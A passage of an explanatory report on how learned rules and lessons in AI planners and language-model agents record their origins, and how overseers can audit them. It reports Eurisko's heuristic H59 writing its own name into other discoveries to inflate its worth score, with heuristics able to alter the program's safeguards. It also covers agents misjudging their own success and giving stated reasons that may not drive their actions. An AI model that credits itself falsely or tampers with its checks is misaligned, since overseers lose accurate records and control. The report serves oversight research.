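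The footprint depends on the solution as well as the problem. In one example, a robot has to move a box from room 1 to room 2 and open the door between rooms 3 and 4. It could push the box straight through the open door into room 2 and then go to room 3 to open the other door. This plan never uses the locked door between rooms 2 and 4, so the key to that door isn't in the footprint. Alternatively, the robot could push the box along with it through rooms 3 and 4, and then it would need the key to get the box into room 2. The footprint would then include the key, even though the starting situation and the goals are the same.

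Veloso and Carbonell tried both measures on planning work in a machine shop and on a robot that moves among rooms with boxes, doors and keys. The table shows the factor by which replay reduced the amount of search:

| Domain | All matching facts | Only facts in the footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Machine shop | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Robot and rooms | 2.0 | 2.6 |

These gains are much smaller than those in the rocket problem and probably more typical, since the new problems shared only part of their structure with the old ones. The 40 problems did not cover the full range of either domain. The figures measure how many options the planner explored and exclude the time it took to find a derivation.

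That time matters in a large library. In general, searching from scratch takes exponentially more work as the solution gets longer. Three options at each of ten steps give 59,049 possible paths, while two give 1,024. Veloso and Carbonell assume that a good guide reduces the average number of options, and that looking through memory for longer tends to turn up a better one. Past a certain point, looking further takes more time than it saves. Their analysis implies that a planner should stop there, even if the library contains a closer match.

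A reviewer can use the footprint on its own as a short list of the starting facts a solution relied on. In *Planning for Complex Tasks* (1993), Veloso compares it to chunking but notes that a footprint explains a whole solution, while a chunk explains how the agent got past one impasse.

### A thousand delivery problems

Veloso also reports a much larger test, in which trucks and aeroplanes had to deliver packages within and between cities. The test had 1,000 problems, each with up to 20 goals and more than 100 starting facts. Few stored derivations would cover a problem of that size, so the planner followed several at once, each covering a group of goals that affected one another. It suspended a derivation when the new problem required extra work, resumed it when possible, and dropped it once its goals had been achieved, even if by other means.

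With a limit of 350 seconds per problem, the planner solved all 1,000 problems when it reused stored derivations and 458 when it didn't. On those 458, reuse made it 3.6 times faster overall and up to about 38 times faster on a single problem. If each unsolved problem is counted as 350 seconds, the total time fell from about 211,000 seconds to 39,500. The real gap may be larger, because nobody knows how long the unsolved problems would have taken. But these totals don't include the time spent finding the derivations, which Veloso reports separately.

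Veloso had worried that the plans might get worse, because the planner combined the derivations in random order to come across new successes and failures to learn from. Of the 458 problems that both versions solved, the guided plan was shorter in 211, equally long in 168 and longer in 79. Veloso also counts the longer plans as 7.9 percent of all 1,000 problems, but 17 percent of the 458 is a fairer figure, since the other 542 had no unguided plan for comparison. The test measured plan quality only by length, so it can't show whether the guided plans were also cheaper or safer.

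Combining derivations makes a plan's origin harder to follow. A reviewer might have to open several old derivations to understand one new plan, and each of these may have been guided by even older ones. The planner merges the old derivations in an arbitrary order.

### Control rules learned by proof

PRODIGY's explanation-based learning module, which Minton described in 1988, produces control rules, the if-then rules that steer PRODIGY's search. The module works from the record of a search and constructs an explanation using a formal theory of the domain and the planner. According to Veloso and Carbonell, it carries out a full proof to find the weakest, or least restrictive, conditions under which the explanation holds. These become the rule's conditions.

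In the rocket problem, one such rule might be not to fly if an object at A still has to get to B and isn't in the rocket. The proof would use the fact that no operator brings the rocket back, so the planner could never load anything left behind. The rule covers any number of objects, and the planner can use it without first finding a similar old problem.

| | Stored derivation | Learned control rule |
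|---|---|---|
| What PRODIGY keeps | A solution with its choices, alternatives and reasons | Some conditions and the choice they favour or rule out |
| Work at the time of learning | Very little | A full proof |
| Work at the time of use | Finding a similar derivation and checking its reasons | Matching the conditions |
| Where it applies | Problems that resemble the original | Any problem that meets the conditions |
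| What a reviewer can see of its origin | The original episode, including failed options | Nothing, unless someone stores the proof too |

*Flexible Strategy Learning* (Veloso, 1994) presents stored derivations as a way to avoid the substantial effort of deriving general rules for individual decisions. Veloso and Carbonell call derivational analogy the ultimately lazy learning method because it leaves all processing until the planner needs it. They don't claim that either this method or the explanation-based one is better. Veloso explains that the earlier results couldn't be compared directly because the explanation-based module had used a more limited planner on much easier problems.

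The methods would also respond differently to a change in the domain. If an engineer added an operator that flies the rocket back to A, the derivation's stored cause of failure would no longer be true, and replay could detect this and allow the early flight. The control rule has conditions about objects and locations but probably none about which operators exist, so it would still forbid the flight. This does no harm in the rocket problem, because one trip is better than two. But if one of the objects were urgent medicine, the outdated rule could cause a needless delay, and a reviewer could not tell from the rule alone why it was there.

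In a derivation, the recorded reason for a choice may simply be the control rule that determined it. A reviewer then needs a separate record for that rule, as with a chunk that appears in another chunk's trace.

In the 1985 version of the proposal, Carbonell describes how to extract general rules from stored derivations. The system looks for a sequence of steps that recurs in several derivations, uses the justifications to find out why the steps were necessary, and turns those reasons into conditions for the rule. In his example, several journeys include locating a bridge, planning a route to it, and planning the rest of the route from there. The justifications show that a river lay in the way and that the traveller was using a land vehicle. Without them, the system could either drop the context and look for bridges where there were no rivers, or keep everything that had happened up to that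 point and produce a rule that rarely applied. At the time, Carbonell had tested the process only on finding routes.

Carbonell also found that people were better at explaining particular decisions than at stating general rules. Carbonell's team interviewed naval experts while building a program to diagnose fires on ships and in buildings. Carbonell reports that experts pressed for general rules tend to produce faulty ones, then admit they hadn't thought of the case in which a rule fails. The naval experts made sloppy decisions that ignored crucial information when simulated fires ran at full speed, but they gave fairly complete reasons for each action when they watched the same kind of simulation in slow motion. This observation comes from one project and concerns giving reasons rather than reviewing them, but it suggests that an overseer might learn more from an expert by asking about the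 episode behind a rule than by asking whether the rule is right in general.

### Watching the reasons for changes

Replay checks old reasons only when a similar problem comes up. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a version of PRODIGY that checks them while it is still planning. Planning a holiday or a large military operation can take hours or days, and the world may change in the meantime. Monitoring everything would take too many resources, so the planner monitors only the facts that influenced its decisions, including those that counted against the options it rejected.

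| Change | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A condition the plan relied on fails | A truck has left the depot | Add steps to restore the condition, or switch to another option |
| Something the plan had to achieve is already true | Someone else has moved the truck into place | Cut the unnecessary steps |
| A group of objects grows | Another package arrives in Pittsburgh, and the plan must load all of them | Add steps for the new package |
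| A condition outside the planner's control fails | Fog closes in on a helicopter's landing site | Switch to another option |
| An obstacle to a rejected option disappears | The weather clears over an alternative landing site | Consider switching |

Veloso and colleagues tested monitoring in preliminary experiments. In an artificial domain with plans of up to 30 steps, they made a shortcut available during planning. With monitoring, the planner detected the shortcut and finished sooner, and it saved more time when the change came early. In a second test, they removed a condition that the current plan relied on. The planner switched to a correct plan with monitoring but produced a faulty one without it. They also tried examples from air campaign planning, in which the goal was to make a river impassable by destroying every crossing that troops could use. The planner added a goal to destroy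 each new crossing it detected and cut the steps for any crossing that went out of use.

These tests show that the mechanism works when an important fact changes. Because the researchers chose the changes, the tests can't show how often a monitor would flag a trivial one. The researchers also didn't settle how the planner should decide whether to act on a flagged change. Checking the world added little overhead in these simple experiments, but they expected the overhead to matter more with many monitors and were working on ways to rank the monitors.

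*Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* raises a related objection to monitoring a plan's preconditions continuously and replanning as soon as one fails. The failure may be temporary, like a traffic jam on a road the traveller won't reach for several hours, and monitoring itself uses resources. Dannenhauer and Cox later combined this kind of monitor with a perception system to focus attention on changes that could affect the system's plans and goals.

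An overseer could apply the same idea to learned rules. If the record behind a rule shows that it relied on part of a map, a monitor could flag the rule for review when that part changes, without waiting for the rule to misfire. The monitor would need a record of the facts behind the rule, which a Soar trace can often supply. To notice that a rejected option has become better, it would also need a record of why the agent rejected that option, as in a PRODIGY derivation.

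### Sharing the reasons with human planners

When people make the plans, the system has no search of its own to collect reasons from. *Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning* (Veloso, Mulvehill and Cox, 1997) addresses this in a system for planning military deployments. The system links PRODIGY's planner to ForMAT, a tool people use to store, search and reuse their past plans. Users state their objectives and link them together, and the system keeps these links as part of the reasoning behind the plan. It can then suggest similar past plans and ways to modify them.

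The project continued as JADE, which *Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution (JADE)* (Mulvehill, Hyde and Rager, 2001) describes in detail. A JADE user builds a deployment plan from groups of military units, each labelled with the tasks it is meant to support. In a plan for disaster relief in Honduras, for example, a group might have the labels "disaster relief" and "construct bypass". These labels show why each group is going, in terms a commander would recognise.

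PRODIGY could generate a whole deployment plan, but in JADE it only makes suggestions. For the Honduras mission, it reminded the user to change the units' destinations and to find a group that could provide temporary bridges. The screen has separate folders for accepted, rejected and ignored suggestions, and the user makes the final decision about what goes where and when.

With JADE, a planner could build a preliminary deployment plan in less than an hour. In a large US military experiment in 2000, the evaluators found that it met the standard set for its core functions, which included linking forces to mission objectives. They gave it a technical rating of "blue", meaning ready for use, but rated it "yellow", meaning undecided, both from the military users' point of view and overall. Mulvehill and colleagues attributed the need for improvement mainly to weak support for detailed editing.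 The evaluation did not compare planners who could see the stored reasons with planners who could not, so it provides little evidence about whether the reasons improved anyone's decisions.

Users told the developers that the labels helped them understand what a group of forces contained, but they made poor use of the labels when searching for past plans. They preferred to accept a suggestion and have the system run the search for them. Many also said that the whole process of reusing earlier plans puzzled them. The developers had overestimated how much users knew about deployment planning, so they added explanations of military terms and doctrine. They also encouraged each group of users to work from a library of plans for its own kind of mission.

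## Records of origin written by the learner itself

In Soar and PRODIGY, fixed program code writes the record of origin, and the learned rules don't edit it. A Soar trace may leave out something important, but the rule firings it lists did happen. A learner that writes its own record can add a false entry that raises its score, or give a reason that sounds right but played no part in the learning. Eurisko, a discovery program from the early 1980s, produced a well-known example of a false entry. Doubtful reasons are more of a concern with agents built on language models, which write lessons about their own work in plain English.

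### Eurisko's creator slots

Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford University, designed Eurisko to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields such as number theory, circuit design and games. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes how the program stored each concept and each heuristic as a unit with labelled slots. Slots whose names begin with "My" describe the unit itself as a piece of data. One unit represented the energy gun, a weapon in a war game about designing fleets of spaceships:

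| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MyCreator | DLenat | Lenat typed the unit in |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981, 16:19:46 | When Lenat did so |
| MyModeOfCreation | EDIT NucMissile | Lenat apparently started from the unit for nuclear missiles |
| MyWorth | 400 | How useful the unit had been to Eurisko, on a scale up to 1,000 |

When a heuristic created a unit, Eurisko recorded the heuristic's name in the unit's creator slot, and the date and a pointer to the current task in its time slot. Eurisko also kept a record of each task, with the reasons for taking it up, the time it took and the results. A reader could therefore trace a concept to the heuristic that produced it, then to the task and the reasons for it.

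Lenat kept this information partly so that Eurisko could learn from it. For example, a heuristic called H12 had worked well many times, so Eurisko tried to generalise it by changing an "and" to an "or" in its test for possible relevance. The new version passed that test far more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and tracked how it performed. Two survived, one in a modified form.

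Eurisko could also derive a sound rule from a mistaken explanation. In simulated battles, ships that relied on energy guns kept losing because an opponent could buy enough armour to be immune to them. From these losses, Eurisko derived the rule that a weapon that cannot hit anything at one of the game's ranges is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat comments that range was not the guns' main problem, but that the heuristic is good anyway. A reviewer who rejected every rule with a faulty explanation would have discarded it.

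### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and colleagues were excited but couldn't see why it was so good. They monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the discoverers. Lenat doesn't explain how worth was calculated, but Eurisko presumably rewarded heuristics for their discoveries, so each false entry raised H59's worth.

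The journalist George Johnson gives a slightly different version in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), in which the heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest worth and put its own name in their creator slots. He adds that the heuristic performed no useful function.

A reviewer who looked up H59's discoveries would have found a list of Eurisko's best work, so the false record looked like a strong reason to keep the rule. People discovered what H59 was doing only because they tried to match its score with something it had done, and failed. A log that heuristics could not write to might have exposed it sooner by showing that each conjecture already existed when H59 added its name.

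Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards the researchers put there. The eventual solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

Protecting a record stops a learner from tampering with it, but the learner can still use an accurate record to apply a bad rule. In another episode, Eurisko came up with a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that it should eliminate them. To apply this heuristic, the program would have needed to know which heuristics were machine-made, and the creator slots recorded that. By luck, this heuristic was one of the first it eliminated.

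### Lessons that language models write

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as clicking a link or calling a piece of software. The model usually isn't retrained between tasks, so the agent learns from experience by storing text about its past attempts and adding the relevant parts to the model's instructions later. In 2023, Reflexion did this with written reflections, Voyager with reusable programs and ExpeL with general insights.

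Newer systems differ in how carefully they record where a lesson came from. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an agent writes up to three short lessons after each web or programming task. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a model writes tips about good strategies, recovering from errors and saving effort. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) presents Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service from the authors' company. The service turns attempts into step-by-step procedures called skills. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests each lesson on other tasks before the agent may keep it.

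| System | Stored with the lesson | Who writes the lesson and its reason | Link to the source attempt | Check that the lesson follows from the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | The task and the attempt | The same model that made the attempt | Yes, in the same entry | None |
| Fang and colleagues | Purpose, steps, trigger, priority and the outcome of the attempt | A model that analyses the attempt | Yes, and merged tips can have several | None, though a model merges duplicates and settles conflicts |
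| Chalef and colleagues | When to use the skill, when to stop, and a history of versions | A model in a "Reflector" role | Yes, down to single events | A model in a "Curator" role, then fixed code |
| Tang and colleagues | When the lesson applies, test cases, results and later violations | A model that proposes the lesson | Not among the items listed | None, but tests show whether the lesson works |

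All four systems improved or maintained strong performance on standard tests. With one of the three models that Ouyang and colleagues tried, the success rate on a set of web tasks rose from 40.5 to 48.8 percent. Fang and colleagues found that tips raised the share of new tasks for which an agent completed every variant from 50.0 to 64.3 percent, and from 19.1 to 47.6 percent among the hardest tasks. But when the tips came from only the three most similar past tasks, the agent did slightly worse than with no tips.

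Chalef and colleagues had a strong model solve tasks and gave the resulting skills to three weaker models. The weaker models' pass rates on the same tasks then rose by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. The main tests did not include new tasks, and most of the gain came on tasks that the strong model had solved.

These scores show that the stored text helps overall. They don't show that any particular lesson is right, or that its stated reason is.

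### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

A lesson depends heavily on whether the model that writes it judged the attempt successful. In ReasoningBank, the same model carries out the task, judges the result without an answer key and writes the lessons. It is instructed to explain why the approach worked if it judged the attempt a success, or to reflect on the causes and work out how to prevent them if it judged the attempt a failure.

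On a set of shopping tasks, the judge's verdicts were right 72.7 percent of the time. In more than a quarter of attempts, the model therefore had to explain a failure as if it were a success, or the reverse. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that the agent's success rate was similar when the judge was between 70 and 90 percent accurate. The agent can thus perform well despite some wrong verdicts, but this also means that overseers can tell little from its overall score about how many of its lessons rest on them.

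Even the stored attempt may not show what the agent saw. Web pages are long, so Ouyang and colleagues use the agent's written thinking instead of its observations at each step. If the agent misread a price, a reviewer who opened the source attempt might find only the misreading.

When a benchmark reports whether the agent succeeded, Fang and colleagues use that result. Otherwise, their system infers the outcome from the agent's reflections on its work, such as a remark that it has noticed an error. An agent that fails without noticing could therefore produce a tip labelled as a good strategy.

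Chalef and colleagues' service stores the reported outcome separately from the strength of the evidence for it, and sets that strength according to who submits the verdict. An agent can submit only a "self-reported" verdict. A test suite or other outside system must be registered before it can submit one, and a human reviewer needs permission. As with Lenat's protected code, the learner can't write the entry that determines how much its own record counts. The service confirms who sent a verdict but can't prove that the verdict is true.

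### Why a link to an episode is not enough

Each ordinary condition in a Soar chunk is there because a rule tested a fact during the episode, and the trace shows that test. But when a language model reads about an attempt and writes a lesson, the link from the lesson to the attempt shows only what the model read. The lesson may be a sound inference, a guess or something the model already believed.

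Fang and colleagues have a model trace an outcome back through the agent's steps to an immediate cause, a more distant cause and a root cause. In their example, a checkout fails because the agent never added a payment method. If the agent later adds one and the checkout goes through, that success is some evidence for the explanation. The explanation remains untested when the agent never recovers, because nobody reruns the attempt with the supposed cause removed.

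*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) shows how a lesson can be wrong even when everything in its source is true. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each of which could be done with either of two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, one worked 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent.

The test went as follows:

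1. In a scripted run, an agent picked the better tool, which failed by chance.
2. A language model read about the run and wrote a lesson, using ReasoningBank's instructions for failures.
3. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

Nakayashiki designed the logs so that one more failure could never make the better tool the worse choice. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions given a lesson written after a failure still chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time. They chose it 0.4 percent of the time when given either an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success instead.

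The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent of one another. Without that statement, a recent failure could reasonably count as evidence of a current fault, so not every choice of the worse tool was a clear mistake. The effect was clear in six models and small or absent in the other five.

ReasoningBank's instructions probably contribute to the problem, because they call for a remedy after every failure, including failures where the agent did nothing wrong. Nakayashiki added three sentences instructing the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, which cut the rate from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. Using a single instruction for both successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1 percent. The tasks were artificial and the models only named a tool, so these figures don't show how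 often working agents make the same mistake. But a reviewer who followed the link from one of these lessons would find that the right tool had really failed, and might well approve the lesson.

A lesson linked to many episodes can still be wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a lesson that an agent had derived many times about services that return results a page at a time. The lesson was to keep requesting pages until one held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items by default, so the agent took the first page for the last, missed the remaining items and failed a task that it had passed without the lesson. The developers corrected the lesson by hand so that the agent would set the limit itself and continue until it reached an empty page. They concluded that a lesson's support shows how often it has recurred, not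 whether it is correct.

A record can also omit something the writer saw. In an experiment from *Hippo* (2026), an agent had to find software projects with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. There were none. The model that wrote the lesson could see the answer key, and it advised answering "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks, agents that retrieved this lesson answered "N/A" even though suitable projects existed, and they failed all eight attempts at each task.

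A later version hid the answer key from the writer and set aside lucky successes. The new lesson explained how to open the user's own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts, and the agents then succeeded in every attempt. Because the developers made both changes together, the comparison can't show which one helped. Still, a reviewer would have needed a copy of the writer's full input, not just a link to the source attempt, to see where the first lesson's advice came from.

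Merging lessons makes their origin even harder to check. Fang and colleagues have a model combine tips from similar tasks, so one tip might include one attempt's advice about finding a password and another's advice about storing a login token. The merged tip keeps the identifiers of all its sources, but perhaps no single attempt tested the whole procedure.

### Checking the evidence and testing the lesson

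Chalef and colleagues check the text against its source in more detail. A model summarises each attempt, citing a recorded event for every claim, and fixed code removes any claim it cannot match to an event. The Reflector then proposes a skill with citations for each part, and the Curator compares the proposal with the evidence. Reviewers see the skill with the evidence marked, while agents receive it without the evidence.

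This should catch invented events, but a real event may still not support a general rule. One of the service's skills, for cooling an item and putting it somewhere, lists a closed appliance as the expected observation after the agent goes to it. Some attempt presumably began with a closed fridge, and a citation could prove it. That wouldn't show that fridges are always closed, or what the agent should do if one is open. The Curator might detect this gap, but it is also a language model, and the service doesn't test new skills before making them available.

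Tang and colleagues instead test what a lesson does. They first let an agent add free-form lessons to its memory after each task. The lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, and the broadest lessons did the most harm. Choosing lessons by how much they improved performance on the original task made errors build up. Some harmful lessons became useful once the researchers limited them to fewer situations.

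In their system, a lesson has to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how to measure success. The agent then tries it out temporarily. For each test case *x*, the system compares the agent's score with and without the lesson:

> Δ(*x*) = score with the lesson − score without it

It uses these differences in three tests:

| Test cases | What the system measures | The lesson passes if |
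|---|---|---|
| Tasks where it should help | The average of Δ | The average gain is large enough |
| Tasks chosen to expose overgeneral advice | The share where the score drops by more than a small tolerance or the expected effect is missing | The share is small enough |
| Tasks that the agent could already do | The average loss, counting gains as zero | The loss is small enough |

A lesson must pass all three tests. If it helps where it should but fails in one identifiable kind of situation, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and retests it. Lessons that pass are still monitored, and the agent stops using any that later cause too many problems.

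In the researchers' experiments, 3.6 percent of the lessons the system kept were still harmful. The method also needs tasks whose results a program can check, which are easier to find for online shopping than for giving advice. A lesson can pass by working on the cases tried, even if its stated reason is wrong. The robot with the badge in the earlier example would have passed every test at a door with nobody behind it.

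### Whether the stated reason drove the decision

Language-model agents also give reasons for individual actions. ReasoningBank instructs its agent to discuss, at each step, whether to use each stored lesson. These remarks may not show which lessons influenced which actions, because the same model writes them and could write that it was following a lesson when it would have done the same thing anyway.

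One way to find out is to change the lesson and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, much as Debrief removed facts from a pilot's situation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, using four agent designs, including ReasoningBank, and 13 language models. They shuffled, emptied or swapped the full records of past attempts, and garbled the short lessons or replaced them with unrelated advice or meaningless symbols.

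Changing the full records usually made the agents much less successful, but changing the lessons mostly made little difference. ReasoningBank gives agents lessons and no full records. Removing its lessons lowered the success rate, but putting nonsense in their place hardly did, so some of the benefit may come from having a block of advice in the instructions, whatever it contains. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many lessons are too vague to guide behaviour, that models rely more on the immediate situation than on retrieved advice, and that for some tasks their existing knowledge is enough.

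This may also help explain why ReasoningBank still worked so well with an unreliable judge. If agents make little use of the content of the lessons, wrong lessons will lower the average score only slightly.

Success rates are a coarse measure, since an agent can take different steps and still finish the task. Nakayashiki's results also show that a lesson can change a decision when it bears directly on a simple choice between two tools. A reviewer therefore can't assume either that a lesson had an influence or that it had none. Neither experiment compared the agents' written reasons with the measured effects, which would be the most direct test of whether the reasons were accurate. A reviewer could rerun an important decision several times with the lesson, without it and with an altered version, then compare the results with what the agent wrote.

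Ordinary logs can at least be used to correct a model's account of what happened. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes an agent that learns skills for using a computer. A model summarises each attempt, and the system checks the summary against the log, deleting any skill use missing from the log and adding any that the summary left out. The system also fixes each skill's original task when it creates the skill, and records which task led to each later edit.

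*AgentTrails* (2026) goes further by reconstructing a dependency graph from an agent's log of tool calls. This graph is the closest equivalent here to a Soar trace, but the system infers the links afterwards, whereas Soar records them as its rules fire. The developers note that there are no benchmarks with known correct answers for judging such records.

### A language model inside a Soar agent

Researchers increasingly compare language-model agents with older agent architectures. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), for example, relates the skills that Voyager stores to those of ICARUS. A designer could also combine the two kinds of system by letting a Soar agent consult a language model when its own rules are not enough. Soar would still write an accurate trace, but the trace would not show how the model produced its answer.

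Suppose a household robot doesn't know where to put a dirty mug. It asks a language model, which answers "in the dishwasher", and the robot's rules turn this into a proposal. What Soar learns depends on where the designer puts the answer:

- If the answer arrives in the superstate, the chunk requires the same advice, so the robot has to ask again each time.
- If the robot stores the answer and recalls it in a substate, as in the technique for learning from instructions, it will go on putting mugs in the dishwasher without asking, even if the advice was wrong.

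In both designs, a reviewer could trace the proposal back only as far as the words "in the dishwasher", because no rule firings produced them. The designer could also have the model give a reason, but that reason would be more text, and nobody would have tested whether it was connected to the answer.

As with instructions, it is safer if the robot's own rules check the answer against the situation. One rule might accept the dishwasher only if the mug's label marks it as dishwasher-safe, and the chunk would then include that condition. The reviewer still wouldn't know why the model suggested the dishwasher, but could see what the robot had checked before accepting it.

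The designer should also save the exact question, the answer and the version of the model. A reviewer could then ask the question again with one detail changed, such as a wooden mug instead of a china one, and see whether the answer changes. If the designer has since replaced the model, the new answers will show how the replacement responds, which may not be how the original model responded when the robot got its rule.

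## What a rule's origin can and cannot show about its safety

A reviewer who sees only the robot's door chunk can agree or disagree with it, but has little to base an argument on. The trace behind the chunk gives the reviewer specific steps to object to. In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) similarly judges explanations by whether they enable a user to act on a system's conclusion or refute it, and warns that some make people happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to reject it. A record of a rule's origin meets this standard well for some safety questions and badly for others.

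### Repeating the reasoning without the rule

The first question is whether the rule reproduces the original reasoning. The definition of a correct chunk in Soar's manual suggests a test: disable the chunk and see whether the agent still reasons its way to the same results. Soar has no command for this yet, but a reviewer can run the test by hand:

1. Make two copies of the agent, turn learning off in both, and delete the chunk from one.
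2. Put both copies in the same situation.
3. Compare their results, including how many results each produces.
4. Change the situation and repeat.

The copies should behave differently only where the chunk fires, so the tester should satisfy the chunk's conditions in every test and vary everything else. With a closed door, a matching badge and nobody around, both copies of the door robot propose opening the door. With a person behind the door, only the copy with the chunk does. The test exposes the overgeneral chunk even if the tester doesn't know what caused the problem. Counting the results would also catch the hospital agent that orders three doses of a painkiller instead of one.

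It is hard to think of testing for a person behind the door, because the chunk doesn't mention people. Trying every situation soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 situations and twenty give more than a million. The record of origin helps here because its warning about a missing fact leads the reviewer to the hazard test, and from there to people near doors. A tester may not need this help in a small domain. For example, a computer could run all 405 combinations of digits that the newer subtraction rule covers.

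Each trial repeats the work that the chunk was supposed to save, and testing a dangerous situation requires a simulator. If Soar learned chunks at several levels from one result and the tester deletes only one of them, another may supply the result before any reasoning takes place. If the reasoning includes a random choice, the tester has to run each situation many times and compare how often each result occurs.

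*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that ACT-R, another architecture for modelling human thought, has to learn a rule several times before using it, whereas Soar needs to learn a rule only once. Researchers who wanted Soar to learn procedures as people do had to modify it to require repetition too. Requiring repetition could delay a rule that came from a fluke, but it wouldn't reliably stop the door chunk, because the robot could learn that chunk on ten mornings in a row without ever meeting a person at the door.

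Even a perfect score on this test leaves the second question open, since both copies could be using the same outdated map.

### Rechecking the premises

A reviewer can use a trace to list what the reasoning relied on and check each item against the world. The chunk rechecks some of these items each time it matches, so the others need more attention.

| What the reasoning relied on | Example | Does the chunk recheck it? | What a reviewer can do |
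|---|---|---|---|
| A fact in the superstate | The badge and the door have the same code | Yes, but only against working memory | Compare working memory with the real door |
| A rule that fired | A matching code means that the door will open | No | Ask the rule's author, or try some doors |
| A fact recalled into the substate | The kitchen is beyond the east door | No | Compare the memory with the current building |
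| The absence of a substate fact | There is no hazard mark | No | Find the rules that could have created the fact |

The last three rows deserve most of the reviewer's time. If the door's code changes and the robot's sensors detect the change, the chunk stops matching. But if the building's managers decide that badges also need a valid date, the chunk will keep proposing to open doors for expired badges.

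Reviewers can also use the same list to trace a rule forward to the chunks that depend on it. Once someone finds that Rule A is wrong, a reviewer who has saved the traces as text can search them for its name to find the chunks that used it directly, then search for those chunks' names to find any that build on them. This would be very hard without the records, because the chunks themselves don't mention Rule A.

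The trace shows that the robot treated a matching code as enough to open a door. It can't establish whether that premise, or any other, is true, so the reviewer has to find out from another source.

### Where the trace runs out

Like the gripper chunk's trace, every chain of chunks ends at rules that a person wrote, and Soar has no record of why they wrote them. This is a serious objection to relying on traces.

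In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey examined the problem in MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections. MYCIN could explain its questions by citing its rules. When asked why it was asking whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, it replied that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. If asked why again, it moved up its chain of reasoning to whether the patient was taking steroids, and then to which organism was causing the infection. Clancey wanted to use the same rules to teach medical students, but found that MYCIN had no way to justify any of them.

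His best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The reasoning behind it runs:

1. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth.
2. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
3. This is an undesirable change to the body.
4. Doctors should therefore avoid the drug.

MYCIN contained only the last step, the rule's own conclusion. The first three steps show when a doctor should break the rule. If a child has a potentially fatal infection that only tetracycline will treat, stained teeth are the lesser harm. A doctor who had only the rule might assume that the drug was deadly to children. Even the age limit is hard to check without the reasons, and Clancey gives it as seven in a later article.

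A rule's author can't always explain the reasons for it. Clancey found that doctors very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. They had stopped thinking about the intermediate steps because those steps rarely change from one patient to the next. When Clancey's team reorganised MYCIN's rules, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the parts were for.

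Some of those parts had little to do with medicine. One MYCIN rule links alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis, but only in patients over 17. The rule's writers assumed that younger patients weren't alcoholics and added the age condition to avoid a pointless question. A reviewer who took the condition for a medical finding might conclude that alcoholism doesn't raise the risk in younger patients.

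Explanations also have no natural end. Asking how tetracycline binds to bone soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey says people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as not wanting black teeth. An overseer needs a slightly different stopping point, where the reasons reach claims that someone can check and value judgements that someone can accept or reject. The tetracycline rule rests on a claim about what the drug does to teeth and a judgement that this is usually worse than using another drug.

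Ten years later, Clancey had become more sceptical about justifications. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) argues that people can construct any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. It recommends recording what was wrong with the previous version and how people had been using it. The abstract describes such reasons as after-the-fact accounts that don't prove a rule correct but help later readers interpret and improve it. Clancey writes that, if he had held this view in 1975, he would have challenged medical students to find cases where MYCIN failed and explain why. Overseers could do the same with learned rules, using the trace to choose the cases.

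### A program generated from its reasons

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, addressed the same gap by having a computer write the program, so that the reasons existed before the code. The test case was an adviser on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. An earlier, handwritten adviser could report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because a patient's calcium was high, but not why high calcium called for less of the drug.

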